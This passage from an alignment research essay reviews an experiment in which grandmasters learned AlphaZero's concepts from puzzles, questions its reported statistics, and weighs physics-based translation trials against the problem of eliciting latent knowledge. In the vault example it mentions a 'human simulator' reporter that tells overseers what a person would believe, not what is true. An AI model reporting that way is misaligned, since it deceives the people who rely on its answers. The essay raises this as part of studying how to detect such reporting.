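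Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of the remaining concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
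|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct solutions rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The evidence still favours learning, but less strongly than the paper suggests.

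The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues compared the chosen examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games only when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, and found that the chosen ones worked better. The grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

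If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without a translation into words. Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what two of their examples of one concept have in common. People may therefore be able to use a model's concept before anyone can state it, but that would not be enough for someone who needs a reliable answer about a diamond.

### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

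A spring has two state variables, so translators can try many changes of variables and check each one thoroughly. A large model may use thousands of variables, and a method that works on the spring may be far too slow there. Size also affects which reporter is likely to come out of training. With a faulty spring sensor, a human simulator only has to repeat the reading, while in the vault it has to imitate a person's reasoning. Training may favour simple reporters, so a small experiment could mislead us about which one to expect in a larger system.

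In a physics trial, the designers also know which quantities the translators should find, and the translators have probably studied physics. Many of the methods in earlier sections work only when researchers can name a candidate quantity in advance, but a model that surpasses experts may use one that nobody has thought of. The altered laws in the trial would help only a little, because even −4x³ is a force that depends on position, and both concepts are familiar. Failure in such a trial would therefore be more informative than success, because a method that can't recover x from u and v is unlikely to work on the vault, while one that succeeds might still fail there.

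Human values are even harder to translate, because they have no equation of motion. Two translators who disagree about which variable is the position can push the mass and see who is right, but no experiment can settle which variable stands for fairness, and people disagree about what is fair.

Christiano and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by asking only about plain facts, such as whether the camera shows what is in the room. They also suggest that answers to such narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very capable system. If they are right, experiments with faulty sensors are closer to the real problem than one would expect from the gap between physics and ethics. But the experiments can't test whether those answers are enough.
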